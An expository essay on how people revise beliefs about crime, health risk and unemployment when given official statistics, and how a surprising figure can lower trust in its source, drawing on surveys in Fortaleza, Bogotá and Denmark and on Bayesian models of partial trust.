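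In both versions of the hurdle model, women were also 2 percentage points less likely to change their estimate. But women made up about the same share of those who changed (54%) as of the whole sample (53%). The difference appears only after the model adjusts for the other predictors, especially whether the interviewer was the same sex as the respondent. Any problem with that variable therefore also casts doubt on the finding about women.

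Carvalho and colleagues call the survey a "natural experiment" because, they state, households were selected and interviewers allocated at random, so neither side could choose the other. But the data contain more same-sex pairs of interviewer and respondent than random pairing should produce. Women were 54% of the 4,030 people interviewed, so the share of same-sex pairs should be about 54% if every interviewer was a woman, 46% if every interviewer was a man, and somewhere in between for a mixture. The actual share among the valid answers was 77%. Missing answers cannot account for the gap, because an all-female team would have produced 2,190 same-sex pairs in the entire survey, and the valid answers alone include about 2,220.

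So something other than chance paired interviewers with respondents of their own sex. Perhaps interviewers tended to pick a household member of their own sex, or the organisers sent women to homes where they expected to find women. Same-sex pairs may then have differed from mixed pairs in the district, the time of day or the interviewer's habits. The large effect might still be real, but the survey cannot establish it as a true experiment could.

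Of the 20 interviewers, 80% had gone beyond high school, so the evidence on interviewers' education depends on only four who had not. If one of those four mumbled the homicide rate or rushed through the offer to change the estimate, the results would show an effect of education. The models treat each of the roughly 2,800 interviews as separate evidence, but the sample for a question about interviewers is closer to 20.

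The models also predict individual decisions less well than their reported success rate of 95.7% suggests. Carvalho and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model gives a person at least a 50% chance of changing their answer and the person changes it, or a lower chance and the person keeps it. A table in the 2015 paper by Costa and Carvalho shows that the highest chance the logit gave anyone was 14.7%. The model therefore predicted that all 2,829 people would keep their answers, and it was right about the 95.7% who did, the same success rate as assuming without a model that nobody would change. The 2023 version keeps the success rate but leaves out the table.

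### Were they sceptical Bayesians?

Carvalho and colleagues start from the same updating rule as Viscusi and O'Connor. They define information quality as ξ/γ, the precision of the new information relative to that of the prior. A person who keeps their first answer may therefore be a Bayesian who puts this ratio close to zero. The predictors of revision are meant to support this interpretation. People changed their answers more often when the interviewer was educated or of the same sex, as we would expect if educated interviewers convey better information and same-sex interviewers are easier to understand or trust.

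The 2015 and 2023 versions report the same coefficients but explain them somewhat differently. In 2015, Costa and Carvalho inferred that people who kept their answers had found the information irrelevant, and concluded that they were "just as rational" as those who changed. The 2023 version attributes the unchanged answers to irrelevant information, a source that lacked credibility, or both, but it adds no new measurement of credibility. It also puts more emphasis on fear of crime and cites research finding that women and older people are more afraid.

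Neither version measures credibility directly. The survey data they use include no question about trust in the Ministry of Justice or belief in the homicide rate. The closest measure is a rating of how well the local police control crime, not whether the government counts murders honestly. Still, people who thoroughly distrusted the state would probably have rated the police badly, and those who changed their estimates gave the police almost exactly the same average rating as the whole sample. This is weak evidence against distrust of the authorities as the main reason people kept their estimates.

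The interviewers' characteristics are a poor substitute for a measure of source credibility, because all 20 interviewers attributed the figure to the same ministry. If people responded more to educated interviewers, the ministry's credibility cannot explain the difference. Those interviewers might have been more credible themselves, or they might have read the number more clearly.

A resident who starts at 35% and rounds her answers to the nearest five points will keep saying 35% only if her revised belief stays at or above 32.5%, so she can give the official rate a weight of at most about 0.07. She would then be giving the ministry's count for a whole city less than a thirteenth of the weight she gives her own belief. She could do that if she held her belief very firmly, but it is hard to see what a firm belief in 35% could be based on. If she had known 100 people for ten years, the official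 rate implies that probably none of them would have been murdered, while an annual risk of 35% implies about 350 murders, more than the number of people she knew.

Suspecting the ministry of dishonesty does little to justify the answers either. The true rate would equal the average answer only if the ministry had counted one in every 943 murders. A resident who thought it had missed nine out of ten would correct the official rate to 0.37%, still far below the lowest first answer in the survey. Residents could reasonably doubt that the risk was exactly 0.037%, particularly since the figure was two years old, but no plausible discount makes answers of around 35% reasonable estimates of how often people are murdered.

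The pattern of changes also fits poorly with the sceptical account. If people differ in how much they trust a ministry, many should trust it somewhat and move part of the way towards its figure, from 40% to 25%, for example. In Fortaleza, people either kept their estimate or lowered it almost all the way to the official figure. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that information may need a minimum level of relevance or trust before it prompts any change. That explains why so many people kept their estimate, but not why those just above the minimum did not make moderate revisions.

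### Other reasons to repeat an answer

Respondents may have kept their estimates to be consistent. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that people who had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information ended with substantially less accurate beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently. The residents of Fortaleza had just told an interviewer their answer, and changing it meant admitting that it had been far off. The interviewer also asked whether they wanted to change their answer, instead of asking the original question again, so a tired respondent could end the topic by saying no.

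The earlier studies also recorded a first answer, and people in them did change their ratings. But the New York homeowners gave their second rating months after the first, and the chemical workers rated a job that now involved a different substance, so neither group had to retract anything. A desire for consistency also explains the all-or-nothing pattern quite well, since someone who has admitted a mistake has little reason to stop halfway to the official figure. The survey can't confirm this explanation because it had no comparison group that heard the official rate before giving an estimate.

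Others may not have understood the rate. The interviewers gave it both as a percentage and as 37 in 100,000, and research on communicating statistics suggests that the second form is easier to understand. But a coin toss and balls in a box are examples of large probabilities, and they hardly prepare anyone for 0.037%. A listener who caught only the "37" might have thought that an answer of 35% was nearly right. Comparing homicide with other dangers might have helped. The University of Pennsylvania's *What Are The Chances of Becoming A Homicide Victim?* does this for the United States. It describes a stadium of 100,000 fans in which nearly 6 become homicide victims over a year, nearly 14 die by suicide and almost 12 die in motor vehicle accidents. In the same stadium, Fortaleza's official rate would mean 37 homicide victims, and the average resident's answer almost 35,000.

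Better-educated respondents were no more likely than others to change their estimates, which suggests that confusion was not the main problem. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that respondents needed only a basic understanding, and that beyond this the interviewer's skill in explaining mattered more. But if explanation mattered, the interviewer effect is evidence about comprehension at least as much as about trust.

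A third possibility is that residents accepted the city's rate but did not think it applied to them. The interviewers had asked about "you" and then quoted a rate for "a person in Fortaleza". According to Americas Quarterly, lethal violence in Brazil is highly concentrated in certain places and populations. A report by Ceará's state research institute (IPECE, 2013) examined how Fortaleza's 2012 homicides were distributed and how this related to social and economic conditions. A young man in a violent district would be right to put his risk well above the average, and Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that a figure adjusted to people's circumstances would have been better.

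But this justifies only a limited gap. Even if every murder victim in the city had belonged to one small group, a risk of 35% would be correct for that group only if it contained no more than one in 943 residents. The differences between respondents also count against this explanation. Older people generally face less violent crime than the young, so they should have found a low figure easier to accept, but they were less likely to change their estimates.

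Fear explains the age difference better. Someone who answers "40%" may be expressing her fear of murder rather than estimating its frequency. Psychologists have found that people asked how likely a crime is may instead answer the easier question of how readily they can imagine it. Hearing the homicide rate corrects a mistaken frequency, but it doesn't make a killing on the next street any harder to imagine. According to Americas Quarterly, street crime and the media amplify Brazilians' sense of insecurity, so seeing robberies could have made a resident more afraid of murder.

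Some of the evidence counts against fear as an explanation. If higher answers expressed greater fear, people with higher priors should have been less willing to change, but they were slightly more willing. The 127 who changed also seem to have treated the question as one about probability, since they lowered their estimates to a few per cent as soon as they heard the rate. Still, fear and a wish for consistency together fit the survey at least as well as distrust of the ministry does. Fear can explain why the first answers were so high, which distrust of the ministry's figure cannot, and a wish for consistency can explain why people kept them.

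The interviewers could have separated these explanations with a few more questions. They could have asked people to repeat the official rate, since anyone who could not had not taken it in. They could also have asked for separate estimates of the risk to the average resident and to the respondent. People who trusted the official rate but thought themselves unusually exposed would have given a low figure for the average resident and a high one for themselves. Finally, the interviewers could have identified the sceptics by asking directly whether the ministry's number was true.

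### The flyer in Bogotá

Less than a year later, researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank tested the effect of giving residents crime information in Bogotá, Colombia, with a design that avoided some of these problems. *Mind the Gap* (Ardanaz, Corbacho and Ruiz-Vega, 2014) reports that the city's homicide rate had fallen from 38 to 18 per 100,000 in about a decade, but many residents were still afraid. Between October and December 2012, interviewers visited 2,029 households in 90 of the city's more than 1,000 police beats. The sample included equal numbers of beats with low, medium and high violence.

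After some initial questions, each respondent chose one of two identical envelopes. One was empty, and the other held a flyer reporting that homicides had halved over the last decade and that robberies had fallen over the last two years. Respondents then said how safe they felt compared with 2010 and with a decade earlier, and rated the police. Nobody had to withdraw an earlier estimate, and the people with empty envelopes served as a comparison group, which the Fortaleza study lacked.

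The assignment was imperfect here too. A few interviewers did not follow the instructions, and in some beats nobody drew the flyer, so Ardanaz and colleagues dropped those observations and analysed the remaining 1,853. About four in ten respondents chose the envelope with the flyer, although two identical envelopes should have split people evenly. The two groups had similar measured characteristics, which reduces the concern.

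| Answer immediately after opening the envelope | Empty envelope | Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Feels safer than in 2010 | 8% | 11% |
| Feels safer than a decade ago | 17% | 18% |
| Police effectiveness against robbery (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Police effectiveness against homicide (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 2.61 |
| Distrusts the police | 39% | 35% |

Of the five differences, only those for safety since 2010, policing of robbery and distrust were statistically significant. So the more dramatic fact, that homicides had halved in a decade, had no detectable effect on the two answers most closely related to it. The flyer also reduced the share of people who distrusted the police without increasing the share who trusted them, which suggests some people moved from distrust to the middle of the scale.

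The effect depended on what people already believed. Before opening the envelopes, 63% said that robberies had increased since 2010, 27% that they had stayed the same and 10% that they had decreased. The flyer raised the share who felt safer by 7 percentage points among people who thought robberies had stayed the same, but by a non-significant 1 point among those who thought robberies had increased. Ardanaz and colleagues conclude that many people dismissed information that contradicted their beliefs. In Fortaleza, by contrast, the people furthest from the official rate were slightly more likely to change their estimates.

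Some doubt about the flyer's robbery figures was reasonable, because they came from police statistics, which include only the robberies that police hear about. Ardanaz and colleagues had the same concern, so they checked the trend against a Bogotá Chamber of Commerce survey that also covers unreported crimes. The survey agreed with the police figures, but respondents had no such check available. Under-reporting affects homicide counts much less, so there was less reason to doubt the flyer's homicide figures.

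Ardanaz and colleagues also report that the effects were about twice as large for people who read the flyer for at least a minute. This is weaker evidence for careful reading than it appears. They attribute the entire overall effect of 3 points to the 48% of recipients who read for that long, which gives about 6 points. This assumes that the flyer had no effect on anyone who spent less time on it, although a person can easily take in two facts in under a minute. With a two-minute threshold, the estimate rises to about 7 points because they divide the same 3 points among fewer readers.

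Two to three weeks later, interviewers reached 81% of the respondents by telephone. The flyer no longer affected opinions of the police, but it still affected how safe people felt. Among recipients, 18% felt safer than in 2010, compared with 13% of the others. The interviewers also asked again about the trend in robberies, which is the closest match to the repeated question in Fortaleza. Only 13% of recipients believed that robberies had decreased, compared with 11% of the others.

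## How a surprising number lowers trust in its source

The updating rule treats ξ, the precision a receiver grants a statistic, as fixed before she sees the figure. But the figure itself can change how much she trusts its publisher, because anyone who is unsure about a source learns about both the world and the source from a single report. Some residents of Fortaleza, for example, may have trusted the ministry less because the homicide rate it reported was so far below their own estimates.

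The economists Jawwad Noor and Yuzhao Yang give a rule for learning both at once in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their receiver has two theories about where reports come from. The source may work as it claims to, or something else may drive its reports, such as a wish to keep the public calm. She mixes the two theories in proportion to her trust and applies Bayes's rule to the mixture:

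posterior(ω) = [τσ(s|ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s|ω)] × p(ω) / T

Here, ω is a possible state of the world, such as a low risk of disease, p(ω) is the receiver's prior for that state, and s is the report. σ(s|ω) is the probability that the source would issue this report in that state if it worked as claimed, and ρ(s|ω) is the same probability under the alternative theory. τ is the receiver's trust before the report, meaning the probability she gave to the source working as claimed. T is the sum of the numerator over all possible states, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

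### An honest agency and a reassuring one

Suppose a health agency tells a woman that the risk of a disease in her town is low. Before the report, she thought the probability of this was 0.1. An honest agency would report "low" with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.05 if it is high. A reassuring agency would report "low" with probability 0.9 regardless of the risk. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this agency is honest (τ = 0.6).

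Under the mixture, the probability of hearing "low" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the risk is low, and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39 if it is high. Her posterior probability that the risk is low is therefore 0.093/(0.093 + 0.351), or 0.21. It would have been 0.68 if she had trusted the source completely.

Her trust in the agency also falls. Given her prior, she expected an honest agency to report "low" with probability 0.14 and a reassuring one to do so with probability 0.9. After the report, her trust drops from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.14/(0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.19.

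Counting cases can show whether these answers are reasonable. In 1,000 situations like hers, 600 agencies would be honest and 400 reassuring, and the risk would be low in one case out of ten.

| | Cases | Reports of "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agency, risk is low | 60 | 57 |
| Honest agency, risk is high | 540 | 27 |
| Reassuring agency, risk is low | 40 | 36 |
| Reassuring agency, risk is high | 360 | 324 |
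| Total | 1,000 | 444 |

The risk really is low in 93 of the 444 cases with a "low" report, or 21%. The agency is honest in 84 of the 444, or 19%. If a woman's starting numbers were right, any other answers would be wrong about how often such reports are true.

Her reasoning is open to criticism for those starting numbers. If the agency has a long and clean record, a trust of 0.6 is too low. But even a woman with a trust of 0.95 would end with a belief of 0.53 instead of 0.68, and her trust would fall to 0.75. A slight suspicion matters this much because she thought an honest agency was very unlikely to report "low". If her prior of 0.1 came from a rumour, the surprise gives her good reason to doubt the rumour but little reason to doubt the agency.

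She could not have known in advance that her trust would fall. If the agency had reported "high", her trust would have risen to 0.93 and her belief that the risk was low would have dropped to 0.01. When she weights the two possible reports by how likely she thinks they are, her expected trust is still 0.6.

Bad news can raise trust in an agency more than good news does. Suppose a neighbour also has a trust of 0.6 but already thinks it 90% likely that the risk is low. A "low" report agrees with her view, but her trust falls slightly, to 0.59, because a reassuring agency would have issued the same report. Her trust would rise only if she had been more than about 94% sure that the risk was low.

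### Why rare reports arouse suspicion

Noor and Yang derive their rule from axioms, or basic conditions on how a person's choices respond to information. They show that a person with complete trust must satisfy a condition they call Homogeneity, which means that her posterior stays the same if the probability of a report is multiplied by the same factor in every state. Only the ratio of the report's probabilities between states matters. In the example, an honest agency is 19 times as likely to report "low" when the risk is low as when it is high.

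Suppose that an honest agency comments on this disease in only one year out of ten. Each year, it reports "low" with probability 0.095 if the risk is low and 0.005 if it is high. The ratio is still 19, so a woman with complete trust still ends with a belief of 0.68 in a low risk. But a reassuring agency would report "low" in most years, whether or not a report was due. For the woman with a trust of 0.6, the report is now much stronger evidence that the agency is a reassuring one. Her trust falls to 0.02, and her belief in a low risk rises only to 0.11. Homogeneity fails under distrust because the factor of ten applies to σ but not to ρ.

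An earlier version of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, dated 4 September 2026, illustrates this with text messages asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. An acquaintance does so with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. Either is therefore twice as likely to ask when in need, while a scammer always asks. Suppose the reader initially puts the probability of a scam at 1% and thinks need and no need equally likely. The relative's message raises the probability of need from 0.50 to 0.66, but the acquaintance's leaves it at 0.50 because the reader is now almost certain that the message is a scam.

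Dropping Homogeneity does not make a person irrational. Noor and Yang prove that someone who drops only this condition must behave as if she followed their rule, with fixed τ and ρ. One of the remaining conditions protects her from exploitation. If she would choose bet A over bet B whichever of two processes generated a report, she must also choose A when she does not know which one did. Otherwise a bookmaker could charge her a small fee to switch to B, reveal the process and let her switch back.

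The result also suggests a way to separate distrust from other reasons for a small revision. Several well-known models of incorrect belief revision keep Homogeneity, so people who fit them would react equally to a common report and a rare one with the same ratio. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which subjects revised less, on average, when the signal was rarer. Distrust of an uninformative source could explain this, but so could difficulty comparing tiny probabilities. Rarity can also make people revise more. Noor and Yang mention that a text from a sibling who normally phones might suggest an emergency.

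The rule assumes that trust in a source does not depend on how accurate the source claims to be. In practice, a statistical agency that claims an implausibly small margin of error could lose trust before it publishes any figures.

### Counting the same report twice

The woman might instead reason in two steps. She first lowers her trust in the agency to 0.19 because of its report, and then works out what a "low" report from an agency she trusts so little implies about the risk. Putting 0.19 into the rule in place of 0.6 gives a posterior of 0.12.

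That answer is wrong because she has counted the report twice, first to lower her trust in the agency and then, through that lower trust, to discount the report itself. The table of cases still gives 21%. If she treats a "high" report in the same way, her average belief in a low risk, weighted by how likely she thinks each report is, falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Before seeing any report, she would therefore expect it to make her more pessimistic on average, which makes no sense because she could have become more pessimistic straight away. The lowered trust of 0.19 is the right starting point only for judging the agency's next report on an unrelated subject.

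In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016; journal version 2022) argue that people commonly make this kind of mistake, which they call pre-screening. People first use an expert's signals to judge the expert's credibility, then use the same signals, with the revised credibility, to form a belief about the world. In their theory, pre-screening can make people disagree about both the facts and the experts, as they do over climate change and medicine, even when they start from the same beliefs and see the same information.

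One prediction is that the order in which people meet experts affects what they end up believing. Suppose the woman has no opinion about the risk, so she starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is low, and consults two experts. She thinks each has a 60% chance of being honest. An honest expert is right 95% of the time, and any other expert guesses at random. One reports "low" and the other "high". If she reasons correctly, the reports cancel and she returns to 0.5 in either order. But if she pre-screens, the first expert's "low" raises her probability to 0.77, and the second expert now looks unreliable because he contradicts her new belief. Her trust in him falls to 0.44. If she then uses that lower trust to weigh his report, she ends at 0.59. If she meets the experts in the opposite order, she ends at 0.41.

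Hsiaw and Cheng conclude that different first impressions of an expert can cause lasting disagreement. In an earlier version of their paper, they also expect that too little trust will be difficult to undo.

A researcher who sees only the final 0.12 cannot tell whether the woman pre-screened, because someone who reasoned correctly but started with a trust of 0.19 would give the same answer. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by asking about trust before presenting the figure. If a survey asks only afterwards, the figure may also have caused some of the distrust recorded. Respondents who started with equal trust but different priors would then report different levels of trust, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that these differences explain why some of them revised less.

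### Nurses, drug addicts and cough remedies

Philosophers who study testimony had modelled trust this way before Noor and Yang. In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003), a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports as if by tossing a coin. If the coin is fair, the listener trusts the source less after a claim she thought less than 50% likely, and more after one she thought more than 50% likely. An unreliable source in this model is useless but harmless, since its reports have no connection with the truth.

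Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for something worse. Their listener considers every reliability from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the source is always wrong. A source that is wrong more often than right is "anti-reliable", and the listener should treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* gives Olsson's equation for the belief:

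new belief = R × P / [R × P + (1 − R) × (1 − P)]

P is the listener's belief in the claim before she hears it, and R is the average reliability she expects. A second equation shifts her expectations towards the reliabilities that make the claim less surprising. Suppose she starts out mildly optimistic, with an R of 0.67 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1), and hears a claim she thought 10% likely. Her belief in it rises to 18%, and R falls to 0.55. If the same person makes another claim she thought 10% likely, on a different subject, R falls to 0.45. Because R is now below 0.5, she will take this person's next claim as weak evidence against itself, although she has never caught the person in an error.

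Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people behave like this. Participants read claims on six topics. For one topic, some read the unexpected claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read the expected claim that the best remedy is plenty to drink. The source was Michael, described either as a clinical nurse specialist or as a drug addict. One group rated how convincing the claim was before and after learning its source, and another rated how reliable the source was before and after reading the claim, all on scales from 0 to 10.

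The researchers ran both versions with volunteers recruited mostly through e-mail lists at Lund University in Sweden, then repeated them with online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

| Average change in rating | Lund volunteers | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after learning that the source was reliable | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after learning that the source was unreliable | −0.72 | −1.73 |
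| Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The Lund volunteers clearly trusted a source less after an unexpected claim. It is unclear whether the online workers did too, since plausible values for the change in their trust ran from −0.64 to +0.22. Collins and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the online workers may have kept their trust because they found the claims less surprising. Before anyone mentioned a source, they rated the unexpected claims 4.31 on average, compared with 2.96 in the Lund experiment.

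The second row of the table suggests that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, because they believed a claim less after an unreliable source had made it. This fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. The materials may exaggerate the effect, though, since a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive and few statistical agencies look as untrustworthy.

Noor and Yang's rule allows a similar reversal if the receiver suspects that the source is more likely to report a low risk when the risk is high. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that the agency hides dangers, reporting "low" with probability 0.95 when the risk is high and only 0.5 when it is low. A "low" report then reduces the probability she assigns to a low risk from 0.10 to 0.08. If she suspects only that the agency reports "low" whatever the risk, her posterior always lies between her prior and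 the belief she would hold if she trusted the agency completely.

Asking people to rate a source twice may prompt them to revise their trust, so Collins and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 416 online workers, that never mentioned reliability. Most participants imagined overhearing Michael make an expected or an unexpected claim, followed by a neutral one, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the neutral claim. Another group saw the neutral claim alone. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Most of this gap came from lost trust, since an unexpected claim lowered ratings by about 0.56 points compared with no first claim, while an expected claim raised them by only 0.09. The statistical evidence for the 0.56-point drop was weaker, however.

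So one odd claim can affect how people judge an unrelated one from the same source. But Michael is a stranger introduced in half a sentence, so his first claim is a large part of what participants know about him. A national statistics office has published thousands of figures, so one surprising number should affect its reputation much less.

### When suspicion protects a false belief

A person who trusts a source less when it contradicts her can hold on to a false belief for a long time. Noor and Yang show that this can happen even if she reasons correctly. In their example, a student is confident in her research but doubts that her adviser is as good a judge as the adviser claims. Unfavourable feedback makes her doubt the adviser more, so she discounts it, while favourable feedback makes her trust the adviser more, so she gives it more weight. If the adviser really is as good as claimed,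 students who start with strong opinions of their own work, high or low, will on average become more convinced of them.

The agency example has the same property. Suppose the agency is honest and the woman faces many questions on which the risk is low one time in ten, as she believes. After a report, her belief that the risk is low will average 0.04, when it should average 0.10. The error comes entirely from her unfounded suspicion of the agency. Noor and Yang find that the amount of trust affects only the size of such a bias, and that its direction depends on whether the source is really more or less accurate than the suspected alternative. If people suspect that a source is more accurate than it claims, surprising reports sway them too much.

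More reports from the same agency would correct her belief only slowly, because a reassuring agency would also keep reporting "low". Matching reports from separate agencies would correct it much faster, if each agency has its own data and an independent 60% chance of being honest.

| Reports of "low" | One agency: belief in low risk | One agency: trust | Separate agencies: belief in low risk | Separate agencies: trust in the first |
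|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

After three reports from separate agencies, the woman thinks the risk is more likely than not to be low. She also regains some trust in the first agency, because the other agencies' reports make its report less surprising. If the reports all came from one agency, which occasionally reports "high" by mistake, she would need about a hundred to reach the same conclusion. This difference depends on the agencies being independent. If they all answer to the same minister, four matching reports may be little more informative than one.

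If the woman later learns for certain that the risk was low, her trust in the agency recovers from 0.19 to 0.61. That is barely above the original 0.6, because a reassuring agency would probably have been right too. If she learns that the risk was high, her trust falls to 0.08.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, by Momme von Sydow, Christoph Merdes and Ulrike Hahn, distinguishes two ways people update their trust in a source. In outcome-based updating, they compare its reports with what happens later, which is how they can learn how reliable a pregnancy test is. In belief-based updating, they compare its reports with what they already believe. Residents of a city have to judge the source of its homicide count this way because no later outcome lets them check the number.

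Simulations of Olsson's model give little reason to recommend it. In earlier work, the same researchers compared simulated people who revised their trust in a source with others who kept it fixed. After ten pieces of evidence, those who revised their trust were no more accurate overall, and slightly less accurate when the source was quite reliable. They did somewhat better when they started with well-founded priors.

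The newer simulations put 50 simulated people in a network where they could share their beliefs. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, those who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the network split into two lasting camps. People in each camp had come to see the other as anti-reliable, meaning more likely to be wrong than right, so the other camp's arguments strengthened their own view. This happened even though nobody in the simulation had a motive to prefer one belief over another.

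Part of the trouble is a subtler kind of double counting. Olsson's listener holds the same disagreement against a source each time it repeats a report, because she stores her belief and her trust separately and forgets how they are connected. If the woman did this with repeated "low" reports from one agency, her trust would fall from 0.19 to 0.06 after the second report and to 0.02 after the third, instead of levelling off at 0.15, and her belief would never rise much above 0.26. A correct reasoner remembers that if the agency is honest, the risk is very probably low, and in that case another "low" report is no surprise.

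Suspicion of surprising reports also affects what sources choose to publish. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news firms whose customers think a firm is better when its reports match their expectations. Firms therefore slant their reports towards what customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. In the woman's town, a "high" report raises her trust to 0.93 and a "low" report cuts it to 0.19, so an agency that cared only about her opinion would always report "high". Statistical agencies don't sell their figures to readers, so the temptation should be weaker, but an official who fears public controversy might still check a surprising number more times than an expected one. In the model, firms slant their reports less when customers receive independent evidence about the truth.

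Some people are better able to use such evidence than others. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) studies people who must work out which of several competing sources is the expert. Those with more precise information of their own are more likely to pick the right source and learn the truth, so competition between sources may widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed people. This is discouraging for public statistics because the people who know least about a subject have the most to gain from an accurate official figure.

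### Learning which sources to trust

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested how well people learn about sources when they can check them. Participants imagined living on an alien planet with a green policy and a blue policy, one of which was better in each round. A news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed each policy, and participants stated how confident they were that blue or green was better. They met four stations for 28 rounds each, without knowing which type they were dealing with:

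| Station | Chance that an expert endorses blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert endorses green when green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% |

In the first version, 123 American adults learned the right answer after every round, and they came to tell the four stations apart. On average, they followed the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and believed the reverse of what the opposite one endorsed. By the end they were almost as accurate with the opposite station as with the helpful one. Schulz and colleagues estimated that participants were mildly trusting at the start, expecting a station's experts to be right about 60% of the time. Participants were no quicker to lose trust than to gain it.

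Participants found bias harder to learn. When three of the biased station's five experts endorsed blue, participants should have been only about 19% confident that blue was better, because a station biased toward blue would normally have produced more endorsements if it were. They were close to 50% confident. They had adjusted somewhat for the bias, but most individuals responded to the biased station much as they did to the others.

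A second version, with 111 people, replaced the clear answers after each round with the judgments of an "Independent Council" of five more experts. Participants knew that each of these experts was right 75% of the time. They still trusted the helpful station more than the random one, but they also still gave the random one some credence. The opposite station misled them into doing worse than chance in the first half of the block, and even by the end they were only slightly inclined to believe the reverse of what it endorsed. They showed no reliable sign of noticing the biased station's slant.

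Official statistics usually resemble the second version, because people can compare a figure with other imperfect sources but rarely learn the exact truth. Of the four stations, the biased one is most like the reassuring agency. But the woman in the example suspected a specific slant from the start, while the participants knew only that some stations might be biased and had to discover how. Argentines faced a similar problem when they had to learn about inflation and the size of the official distortion at once, although they could check price tags. The experiment also deliberately removed politics and past experience, so its mildly trusting participants may be a poor guide to how people respond to figures from a government they already dislike.

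## Who reports the number: unemployment, air pollution and climate forecasts

In early 2013, unemployment in Denmark was 6.5%, up from about 2% five years earlier, and the governing coalition, led by the Social Democrats, was under pressure over the economy. In *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters*, Alt, Lassen and Marshall (2016) report an experiment from that time in which interviewers gave Danish voters the same unemployment forecasts but randomly varied whether they came from the central bank, the government or the Liberals, the main opposition party. Voters trusted these sources to very different degrees.

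### One forecast from three sources

The experiment was part of an annual telephone survey, and the analysis covers 5,705 Danes of working age. They first estimated the current unemployment rate. The interviewer then asked most of them to assume that one of the three sources expected a rate of "almost 7%" or "around 5%" in 2013, while a control group heard no forecast. Everyone then gave their own best estimate for that year. The researchers used the word "assume" to avoid lying, because only the central bank had published such a forecast (almost 7%). An extra group heard the bank's real forecast without that word and gave much the same answers.

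In the control group, 67% trusted the central bank, 27% the Liberals and 17% the government. On average, they expected an unemployment rate of 9.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each forecast moved expectations from that average. Alt and colleagues call voters "sophisticated" if their estimate of current unemployment was within 1.5 points of the truth, as it was for 56% of the sample.

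| Source and forecast | Everyone | Unsophisticated voters | Sophisticated voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast (average expectation) | 9.0% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Central bank, almost 7% | −1.12 | −2.50 | −0.03 |
| Government, almost 7% | −0.85 | −1.88 | +0.07 |
| Opposition, almost 7% | −0.92 | −1.80 | −0.23 |
| Central bank, around 5% | −1.66 | −2.39 | −0.91 |
| Government, around 5% | −1.22 | −2.29 | −0.62 |
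| Opposition, around 5% | −1.34 | −2.19 | −0.78 |

Judging by these averages, the 5% forecast had a weight of 0.41 when it came from the central bank, 0.33 from the opposition and 0.30 from the government. The gap between the bank and the government is statistically significant but small, given that almost four times as many people trusted the bank. Many Danes who did not say they trusted the government still moved towards its figure. Some may have picked a number near the one they had just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring should affect answers equally whatever the source, so the differences between sources are better evidence of credibility than the size of any one revision.

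The bank's 5% forecast lowered unsophisticated voters' expectations of unemployment no further than its 7% forecast did, so they gave it less weight (0.37, compared with 0.56 for the 7% forecast). They may have trusted the bank less when its figure was further from their own, or learned only that unemployment was lower than they had thought.

### Reports against interest

A government benefits from good economic news and an opposition from bad, so voters should interpret the same forecast differently depending on who makes it. Suppose a voter thinks unemployment is equally likely to rise or fall. The government announces a fall 95% of the time when unemployment is going to fall, but also 60% of the time when it is going to rise. Conversely, the opposition announces a rise 95% of the time when unemployment is going to rise, and 60% of the time when it is going to fall.

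Over 100 falls and 100 rises, the government would announce a fall 155 times and be right 95 times, or 61%. The opposition would announce a fall only 45 times and be right 40 times, or 89%. When announcing a rise, the government would be right 89% of the time and the opposition 61%. The two parties are equally dishonest, but a voter can learn a lot from either one when its report hurts its own cause. The health agency suspected of habitually reassuring people gained trust in the same way when it reported a high risk.

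Alt and colleagues connect this idea with costly signals, a concept from the economist Michael Spence. In his example, a degree shows an employer that a worker is able only if a less able worker would find it too costly to get one. Similarly, an opposition party may lose votes by praising the economy, so voters can infer that the praise is probably sincere. Alt and colleagues also cite studies in which surprising newspaper endorsements had a disproportionate effect on how people planned to vote.

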